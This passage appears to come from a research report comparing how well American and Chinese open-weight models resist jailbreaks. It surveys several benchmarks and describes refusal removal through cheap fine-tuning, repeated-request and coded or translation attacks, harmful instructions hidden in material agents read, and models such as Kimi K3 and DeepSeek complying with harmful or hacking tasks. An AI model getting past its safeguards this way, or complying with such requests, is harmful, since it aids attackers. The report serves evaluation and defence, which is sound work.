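*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, tests K3 with actual jailbreaks. The university's developers ran 88 sets of safety tests on K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash (a smaller relative of V4 Pro) and their own model, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Twenty of the sets covered jailbreaks and similar attacks, and five used conversations of more than one turn.

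K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for safety in conversation, slightly ahead of the university's model at 0.970. On jailbreaks, the university's model scored 0.918 and clearly beat V4 Flash. The developers caution that all these scores are probably too high because no attacker adapted to the models' answers. They also have a stake in how their own model compares, though less of a stake in how the Chinese models rank against each other.

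K3 seems to refuse less reliably when the harm comes from what it does with its tools. In July, government testers found that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Differences among Chinese developers

The Abu Dhabi team also gave agents from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek the same 254 malicious tasks. The agents worked in sealed test environments with browsers, files and code. Most tasks were openly harmful requests, but some hid harmful instructions in material the agent read, and others built up to the harm over several turns. GPT-4o judged most of the results, and people judged the multi-turn tasks.

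| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tasks fully refused | 62.2% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| Malicious tasks that gained no usable help | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Openly harmful requests that gained no usable help | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest and V4 Flash the least safe. With 254 tasks, the 13-point difference between them on the second measure is probably real, but the 6-point difference between GLM-5.2 and K3 could be due to chance. The order agrees with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was potentially the most jailbreak-resistant Chinese model it had tested. GLM-5.2 also completed fewer harmless tasks, but by the team's count it wrongly refused only one of 57, so excessive caution was not the main cause.

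DeepSeek did worse than the other Chinese developers in most of these comparisons, and its training seems to be part of the reason. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.9 for jailbreak robustness in *aiXamine* after DeepSeek retrained it on R1's output, compared with 55.4 for Meta's own version. Both versions started from the same underlying model, so the difference must come from what each company did afterwards. DeepSeek might have taught the model to reason without giving it enough new examples of when to refuse.

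The others are harder to rank because their order changes with the test. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published scores from a Stanford benchmark of how safely models respond to risky requests. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 0.79 out of 1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air 0.55 and DeepSeek R1 0.48. In Cisco's multi-turn test from the same month, GLM-4.5-Air was the most resistant Chinese model and the smaller Qwen3 32B was the least resistant. The rankings may differ because Alibaba's larger model is safer than its smaller one, or because Qwen3 refuses risky requests well until an attacker persists.

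The Stanford scores also show that some Chinese models were already ahead of some American ones in 2025. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.71, below Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and xAI's closed Grok-4 scored 0.40, below DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek sometimes trailed Meta only narrowly, but the gap was clear on HarmBench, where Maverick scored 0.66 and R1 scored 0.47 in a second set of Stanford scores from the Future of Life Institute (2025). Whether Chinese models looked better or worse than Meta's in 2025 therefore depended largely on whether a tester chose Alibaba or DeepSeek to represent them.

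### The age of the American models

The newer Chinese models have mostly faced older American ones, or none at all.

| Test | Newest Chinese models | American open models |
|---|---|---|
| aiXamine | Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Llama 3.3 (December 2024), gpt-oss (August 2025), Gemma 4 (2026) |
| MLCommons | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 (2026) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025), Gemma 4 (2026) |
| Ubicloud | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 (2026) | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
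| FAR.AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | none |
| Anzen | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | none |
| K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and Kimi K3 (July 2026) | none |

A later release can help a model in tests like these, because its developer has had longer to train it against published attacks. Qwen3.5 came out six months after gpt-oss and over a year after Llama 3.3, so part of its lead could reflect that extra time.

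Age is unlikely to explain the whole lead, though. The attacks in the Qatari test had been public since 2023, so OpenAI and Meta had also had time to prepare for them. Gemma 4 came out in the same year as Qwen3.5 but did much worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026, was still vulnerable to a jailbreak written for its predecessor.

None of the six tests included the newest American models, Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo, which came out after most of the testing. Llama's poor scores may be a bad guide to how Muse Spark Open would compare with Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3, because the newer model had extra safety training.

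## When the attacker controls the weights

Prompt-based tests measure a model as its developer released it. Anyone who downloads the weights can also alter the model, so the attack success rate from such a test is only a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. The few studies that altered both American and Chinese models found no American advantage.

### What a downloaded copy allows

Fine-tuning means training a released model further on selected data. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their own work. It can also undo refusal training, by accident or on purpose, whereas refusal removal is always deliberate.

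Neither has to be expensive. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article about a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, describes one case in which fine-tuning that cost less than $200 cut a 70-billion-parameter open model's refusal rate to about 1%. It also reports that people have removed refusals from large open models within days of release, and that removal has worked even on Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Nobody has shown publicly whether the newest and largest models resist this removal better.

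CAISI has noted that users can circumvent safeguards on models they host themselves, and the developer can't reverse this. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it, so a copy with its refusals removed keeps working for as long as someone keeps the file.

### TamperBench

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusal training harder to undo, but tested them so differently that nobody could compare the results. Some reported that a defence withstood thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers found that the best lasted only several hundred. To make results comparable, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on every model in *TamperBench*.

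The main test covered 21 versions of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the French company Mistral's 7B model, all with about eight billion parameters or fewer. Five were Llama models that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The test included nine kinds of tampering, two of which used only harmless training data.

For nearly every combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the selected model might have complied with every request but been too damaged to be useful. An automated judge gave each answer a StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1, where higher is more harmful.

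All 21 models failed under the most effective attack, which pushed each one's average score above 0.74. The ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across malicious attacks, so the American, Chinese and French models in that group scored almost the same.

The table compares Llama 3 and Qwen3 after malicious tampering. The third and fourth rows cover only one type of fine-tuning, and the procedure differed slightly for the larger models.

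| Result after tampering | Llama 3 (US) | Qwen3 (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, 8B models | 10% | 11% |
| Average harm score from a second judge, 8B models | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Harm score after one type of fine-tuning, 8B models | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Harm score after one type of fine-tuning, larger models | 0.93 (70B) | 0.86 (32B) |

Llama's harm scores were slightly worse than Qwen's, but the two had practically the same refusal rate. Llama's answers were a little more specific and convincing, which raises a StrongREJECT score, so the difference probably reflects the quality of the answers more than how long the safeguards lasted. The larger models were no harder to tamper with than the small ones.

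Most of the special defences made little difference. One hardened Llama model had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but even before the team attacked it, its general knowledge score was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the original, so few people would choose it. Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack, and one cut Qwen3 8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but none withstood the full-strength attacks. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain said that current defences don't yet seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe.

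TamperBench tested only one American model family, Llama, and one Chinese family, Qwen, so it can't settle the comparison between countries. It included no Gemma, gpt-oss, DeepSeek or Kimi models. But it found no sign that Meta's heavier investment in safety training made Llama's refusals last longer under tampering.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI altered the model as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier developers were wrong to estimate an open model's danger from how often it refused harmful requests, because those tests covered only the released version and a determined attacker would change it.

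The OpenAI team imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% and preserved its general abilities. The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

Once a model no longer refuses, the harm it can do depends on what it knows and what tasks it can complete, so testing it measures something different from jailbreak resistance. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused them all. After extra training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability.

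OpenAI compared the altered model with three Chinese ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with the Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
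| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | clearly better than all three |

The altered model beat o3 by one point on the test of practical knowledge and scored lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not greatly advance them.

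The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the released model had never refused the hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 likewise refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on hacking challenges, and every model failed completely in simulated networks unless it had hints. OpenAI used only o3 as a baseline for hacking, so these results don't cover Chinese models.

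The biology comparison is also uneven. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a web browser. It didn't fine-tune the Chinese models but used jailbreaks to get past their refusals, and it mostly tested them without browsing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the same training might have raised the Chinese models' scores too. The results therefore can't show that gpt-oss would be more dangerous in an attacker's hands, even where it scored higher.

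OpenAI wanted to release the model, which gave it a reason to find the risk acceptable. But it invited outside experts to review the method. OpenAI says the experts made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent.

Developers can also try to protect open models by leaving dangerous knowledge out of them. In principle, this protection could survive refusal removal, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but the cut seemed to have little effect on biology scores when OpenAI compared the model with o4-mini, which had no such cut. A more thorough filter might work better.

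The case for releasing gpt-oss also depended on the Chinese models. If R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 could already do nearly as much harm, one more model of similar ability would change little. That argument is reasonable for a single release, but every developer can use it by pointing to the previous release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could still take open models to a dangerous level. Open models have improved since August 2025, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a whole company network. OpenAI's reassuring findings about gpt-oss therefore don't carry over to newer models.

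### Asking again and again

Some attackers may simply repeat a harmful request without altering the model. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested this as the baseline for a larger FAR.AI study of 50 models. They sent each plain request 115 times and counted it as a success if at least one answer gave strong, practical help.

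The requests came from two sets. ClearHarm has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. StrongREJECT covers a wider range of subjects. The table shows how many requests eventually succeeded.

| Model | Developer | ClearHarm | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Alibaba (China) | 0.6% | 4.2% |
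| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | 8.9% | 15.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai (China) | 16.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta (US) | 49.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 67.0% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 78.2% | 34.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 81.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek (China) | 83.2% | 21.7% |

Both countries have models among the most and least resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI's larger model and Alibaba's each complied with only one of the 179 ClearHarm requests. Meta's models were far less resistant than those from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Repeated attempts made some of these models comply much more often. Llama 3.1 405B complied with at most 24% of the ClearHarm requests in any group of five attempts, but with 67% over 115 attempts.

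The choice of requests matters most for DeepSeek's R1-0528, which complied with 83% of one set and 22% of the other. StrongREJECT had been public since 2024, so DeepSeek may have trained the model on similar questions, though the study doesn't test this.

The results also depend on the judge. Struppek and colleagues used one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba, and the table counts an answer only if both rated it harmful enough. With Alibaba's judge alone, gpt-oss-120b would have scored 47% on ClearHarm and Qwen3-Next Thinking under 10%. With OpenAI's alone, they would have scored 8% and 3%. Qwen did better under either judge, and the two models tie only under the stricter combined rule. Llama 3.3 and R1-0528 did badly under both judges.

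Whoever runs a model can also choose whether it reasons before answering. With reasoning off, gpt-oss-120b's rate on ClearHarm rose from 0.6% to 30%, which fits the idea that its refusals depend on recalling OpenAI's rules. R1-0528's rate fell from 83% to 14%, making it the safer of the two on this set. The team counted harmful material in a model's written reasoning even if the final answer was a refusal, which may explain much of R1-0528's high rate with reasoning on.

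The attack that the study was mainly about, which requires control over how the model runs, defeated almost every family it covered.

The team also tested versions of three models whose refusals had been removed, asking each ClearHarm request five times. The altered gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to 98% of requests, compared with 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Before the alteration, OpenAI's model had been one of the hardest to misuse with plain requests. Three models are too few to show that refusals are easier to remove from American models, particularly since some removal methods may suit one model better than another.

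### Which models offenders use

No public source seems to count real crimes by the AI model's country of origin. Tech Against Terrorism comes closest, with a record of more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that these cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, but it doesn't break them down by the model's country or separate open models from closed ones.

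A breakdown of known cases would be hard to interpret anyway, because they probably overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted services such as ChatGPT. A company that hosts a chatbot can keep records of conversations, which may later reach investigators, while a model run on someone's own computer leaves no such record with a provider. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

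Popularity would also distort the count, because most popular open models are Chinese. If offenders chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, most misuse of open models would involve Chinese ones even if American models were just as easy to misuse. A useful comparison would divide the number of offences by each model's total use, but nobody can reliably measure how much downloaded copies are used.

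Criminals who want a model that doesn't refuse requests can find both American and Chinese ones. Struppek and colleagues used a publicly available altered version of Google's Gemma 3 in their research, and Wallace and colleagues cite "uncensored" versions of models based on DeepSeek's R1. These examples don't show how many criminals use such models.

### What removable refusals are worth

A common reply is that refusals still stop casual misuse, even if an expert can remove them. Many people use an open model through a company's chatbot or a hosting service and never touch its weights, so the refusals its developer trained into it still apply. For these users, the difference between gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 in the plain-request test is a real difference in protection.

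Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark partly supports this reply. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open. Each prompt was a single question with no jailbreak. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. Refusals therefore stopped many users who admitted to bad intentions, but users could often get past them by lying about their purpose.

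Two models in the pilot had no refusal training left, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The intact models were clearly safer, and their ranking did not follow country of origin. The safest included Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind.

The reply's weak point is its assumption that every offender must remove the refusals personally. One skilled person can remove them and publish the result. Others then only need to find and run that version, which takes little more skill than running the original. Refusals may still deter people who act on impulse or don't know that altered versions exist, but they do much less against someone prepared to spend an evening looking for one. The first group matters, since *Guardrails Under Test* treats individuals who radicalise themselves online as a greater concern than organised groups.

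Models in ordinary use can also lose their safeguards by accident. In TamperBench, fine-tuning on harmless text alone raised models' harm scores. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 afterwards, well below its 0.85 under malicious attacks but still high for a customer-facing model. A business that adapts an open model should therefore retest its refusals before using it, whichever country the model came from.

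Refusals are worth training into open models for these ordinary users, and developers who do it well deserve credit. But refusals offer little reassurance about a determined attacker, who has more reason to choose a model by its ability than by how well its safeguards survive tampering.

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test how well refusals withstand attempts to remove them before publishing weights, and companies that host open models to take on safety obligations. Those obligations could matter most for very large models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Few people can run a model that size at home, so most offenders would need someone else to host an altered copy. Responsible hosts could refuse, but an operator in a permissive country could offer the altered copy to anyone with an account.

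## Where the tests agree, where they conflict and why

Researchers have run at least fourteen tests in which American and Chinese open-weight models faced the same attacks. An American model did best in seven, a Chinese model did best in two, and five had no clear winner. This suggests an American advantage, though none of the seven American wins came against a Chinese model released in 2026.

Three of the fourteen come from papers with a different main purpose. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages and culture, includes a test of multi-turn jailbreaks. Gemma 2 27B resisted 80% of the attempts, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B each resisted 60%, and DeepSeek-R1 14B resisted 40%. All these rates are multiples of 20, so there may have been as few as five attempts per model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues' *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) and Maple, Kumar and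 Tapwal's *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) are about how to measure jailbreaks, and their experiments happened to include models from both countries.

The first fourteen rows below compare open models with open models. In the last three, most or all of the American models were closed.

| Tester and date | American models | Chinese models | Attack | Judge, where known | Which did better |
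|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek R1 | automated | refusal detection, human checks | almost equal |
| Scale AI, 2025 | three Llama models | Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek R1 | prepared prompts | panel of language models | Llama |
| Chang and colleagues, November 2025 | Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.5-Air | single prompts and conversations | GPT-3.5 Turbo (conversations) | Gemma, then gpt-oss, in conversations |
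| Munich team, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, Phi-4 | Qwen3 4B, DeepSeek-R1 8B | older and new attacks | automated harm score | gpt-oss on two older attacks, the others on new ones |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, February 2026 | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 | Qwen3 1.7B, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | public jailbreaks | language model, human checks | DeepSeek |
| LJ-Bench, 2026 | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 72B | mostly fixed prompts | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma |
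| Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, May 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | coded requests | HarmBench classifier | Llama |
| Murcia and IBM, May 2026 | gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 8B | five methods | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b |
| MLCommons, 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 | single-turn jailbreaks | automated | no split by country |
| *Inspect India Evals*, July 2026 | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B, DeepSeek-R1 14B | conversations | – | Gemma |
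| *aiXamine*, August 2026 | gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Llama 3.3, Phi-4 | Qwen3.5, DeepSeek R1-0528 | ready-made, coded and adaptive | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5 |
| FAR.AI, 2026 | gpt-oss, Llama 3 and 4 | Qwen3-Next, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, R1-0528 | plain requests, repeated | two language models | gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next tied |
| Ubicloud, 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | old jailbreaks | – | Nemotron and Kimi about equal |
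| Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026 | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | eight methods | three different judges | Llama 2 |
| CAISI, September 2025 | gpt-oss and three closed models | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | public jailbreaks | – | American average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | closed only | GLM-5.2 | best of 30 public jailbreaks | automated | American models, on biology |
| Anzen Research, August 2026 | closed only | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | probably plain questions | StrongREJECT score | DeepSeek V4 Pro |

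Counting wins favors the American models because testers often included more of them than Chinese models. The Murcia and IBM team tested three American models and one Chinese one, so an American model would have had a three-in-four chance of coming first even if country made no difference.

Most of the Chinese models were also old, and only three of the fourteen tests included any from 2026. Qwen3.5 did best in one of those three, and neither country's models were clearly ahead in the other two.

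The last three rows add little to a comparison of open models, because CAISI gave no separate score for gpt-oss and the other two tests included no American open model.

### Results that hold across tests

Llama's weakness against persistent attackers is the most consistent finding. Automated or multi-turn attacks succeeded against large Llama 3 models 96% of the time in Cisco's first test, 87% in its second and 98% in *aiXamine*. In the Murcia and IBM test, these attacks succeeded on every request within 50 attempts. The testers used different requests, attackers and judges, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain the result.

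DeepSeek's full-size 2025 models did about as badly. Attacks on them succeeded 80% to 100% of the time in both Cisco tests, in CAISI's, and in the adaptive part of *aiXamine*.

Several tests also agree that gpt-oss stops most familiar jailbreaks. Their results differ on how well it resists an attacker who adapts, partly because some tests used stronger attacks and allowed more attempts.

Other conflicts are harder to explain, including Gemma 3 1B's opposite results in the tests by Cisco and by Jaiswal and colleagues. The success rate of multi-turn attacks on gpt-oss-20b also doubled when Cisco retested the unchanged model. Since one company's results can vary this much, small differences between separate studies are very weak evidence that one model is more resistant than another.

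### What a success rate depends on

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates makes sense only if both measure the same thing and do so accurately. Many published comparisons fail the first condition. For example, an earlier study of Llama 2 13B reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but the researchers judged the best of 392 answers to each request for the first attack and only one answer for the second.

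The team then sent Llama 2 7B plain requests, without any jailbreak, and collected 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Much of that method's success could therefore have come from repeated tries.

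The choice of requests also affects the results. The 160 requests in that experiment came from the earlier study, whose researchers wrote them to break AI companies' usage rules. But some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. A model that gives useful answers to such requests still gets a worse safety score.

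The attacker's effort can matter even more. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which Milad Nasr and others tested 12 defences. Fixed attacks often had a success rate of almost 0%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Attack length can also change how models rank. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the 15 closed models Cisco tested ranked differently in conversations than with single prompts.

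Maple, Kumar and Tapwal used 100 HarmBench requests to test 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the harmful request in that code. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on 50 requests. The table shows how Llama's lead over Qwen changes with the version of the attack and with the judge. Each judge's average is calculated from the published results for each attack.

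| What the testers reported | Llama | Qwen | Llama's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded attack, average of 36 versions | 2.7% | 7.1% | 4.4 |
| Coded attack, most successful version | 17% | 52% | 35 |
| Coded attack, requests that at least one version broke | 43% | 85% | 42 |
| Eight attacks, judged by missing refusal phrases | 44.8% | 73.5% | 28.8 |
| Eight attacks, judged by a trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 3.0 |
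| Eight attacks, judged by Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 10.0% | 23.3% | 13.3 |

Llama is ahead in every row, but a tester who published only one row could make its lead look trivial or enormous. The coded-attack test is poor evidence about American and Chinese models in general, because it compared an eight-billion-parameter Llama with a Qwen model less than a tenth of its size.

The judges' scores differed most for attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. These attacks succeeded 96% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time under StrongREJECT. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 answers selected from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

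A judge can also favour one model over another. If it makes errors at a steady rate, the expected result is

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers wrongly flagged

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge catches 90% of one model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the other model, the measured rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%. This false gap of 14 points is larger than American models' 11-point lead in Cisco's multi-turn test when Gemma is excluded.

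A judge's error rate can differ from one model to another. The team cites a study in which two judges often misclassified safe answers from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. Testers should therefore check a judge's accuracy separately for each model they compare.

The instructions a model receives before the attack can matter as much as the judge. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, researchers used the system message to give seven open models different personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted, and kept the attack prompts the same. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to as much as 58%, while another's on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Plain harmful requests failed under every personality, so the personalities alone didn't stop the models from refusing. The researchers had prepared the attacks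 on models without a personality, which could explain some of the falls but not the rises.

Reasoning settings and filters can also change the result, as they did for R1-0528 and Kimi K3, and developers of later models have had more time to train against published attacks. Size matters even within one family. In *aiXamine*, jailbreak robustness ranged from 45.6 for the smallest Gemma 4 model to 73.6 for the largest.

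### What repeated attempts do to a small difference

If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to a model that fails 5% of single tries and one that fails 15%.

| Tries | Model that fails 5% of single tries | Model that fails 15% | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
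| 5 | 23% | 56% | 33 |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | 32 |
| 60 | 95% | over 99% | 5 |

As the number of tries increases, the gap between the models first grows and then almost disappears. The safer model would look much better in a test with five tries, but the two would look about the same in one with 60. The later rows, with more tries, are arguably more relevant to a downloaded model.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. An average success rate of 5% could mean that half the requests have a 10% chance and the other half have none. Twenty tries per request would then succeed on 44% of requests, not 64%. In the extreme case, 5% of the requests work every time and the rest never do, so more tries wouldn't raise the success rate above 5%.

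When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's answers more random, the jailbreak success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% at most settings. But the success rate over 49 tries rose, because more of the requests had at least a small chance of working.

The formula overestimates the success of the Murcia and IBM attack over many attempts. The attack succeeded on 40% of requests to gpt-oss-120b within ten attempts, which is what an independent 5% chance per attempt would produce. At that rate, it would have succeeded on 92% within 50 attempts and 99% within 100. It actually succeeded on 74% and 90%, probably because it succeeded on the easiest requests first, leaving the harder ones for later attempts.

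Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, because a person or program that learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first.

A model with randomness turned off will normally give the same answer every time. The Qatari team ran *aiXamine* with this setting and sent each test prompt once, so its scores don't show what a user could gain by repeating a prompt to Qwen3.5 or gpt-oss.

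Sampling more answers per request can raise the measured success rate sharply, even for a cautious model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at a common randomness setting. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 50% under the StrongREJECT-style judge, 80% under the classifier and 100% under phrase-matching. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

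Some of those successes may be the judge's mistakes, which also accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a model that refuses all 100 attempts at each request will still appear to fail on about 63% of the requests.

### Nationality, safety investment or age?

A model's country of origin explains little of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Among the American models in *aiXamine*, gpt-oss-120b scored 44 points higher than Llama 3.3 for jailbreak robustness. Among the Chinese models, Qwen3.5 27B scored 48 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3.5 scored only 8 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek only 4 points higher than Llama.

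FAR.AI found a similar pattern when it made repeated plain requests, with success rates ranging from below 1% to above 80% among each country's models. A country's average in such tests depends mostly on which of its developers the tester included.

The developer's investment in safety is a better explanation, and the contrast between Llama and gpt-oss supports it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety rules, while Meta expected the businesses using Llama to add much of the protection. In every test that included large models from both families, gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks better overall. Age can't easily explain the difference, because Llama 4 Maverick came out only four months before gpt-oss yet did far worse on FAR.AI's plain requests.

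But outsiders can't see how much a developer invested. If they infer the investment from a good test result and then use it to explain that result, their argument is circular. Company documents aren't a reliable guide either. A few months after Chang and colleagues classed Alibaba as focused on capability, it released Qwen3.5, which outscored every American model in *aiXamine*, open or closed, on jailbreak robustness. Alibaba may have changed its priorities, or its documents may have been a poor sign of them.

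The type of training seems to matter more than the amount of money behind it. *aiXamine* concludes that, for models with more than about four billion parameters, safety depends mainly on how the developer trained the model to behave. Its best evidence is a group of models that started from the same weights but were trained differently, including the Llama model that became easier to jailbreak after DeepSeek retrained it.

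Some of the difference also comes from caution. In *aiXamine*'s results, models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless questions, with a correlation of −0.39. This accounts for only about 15% of the variation, so developers can evidently improve one without making the other much worse.

A model's generation affects its resistance to jailbreaks, but newer models aren't always stronger. Google's small closed Gemini model improved from 50 to 70 in *aiXamine* between versions 2.5 and 3, and Anthropic's small Claude model improved from 71 to 98 between versions 3.5 and 4.5. The providers' filters stayed on, so better filters could account for part of those gains. Among open models, Gemma became weaker in its third generation and stronger in its fourth. Llama 2, from 2023, resisted jailbreaks better than Qwen3, from 2025, under all three judges that Nguyen and colleagues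 used.

The effects of a model's age and its developer are hard to separate. Qwen3.5 came out about nine months after DeepSeek's R1-0528, so part of its 48-point lead in *aiXamine* could come from the extra time. But DeepSeek's own 2026 model, V4 Pro, still fell to a jailbreak written for its predecessor, so Alibaba seems to have improved jailbreak resistance more than DeepSeek did in that time.
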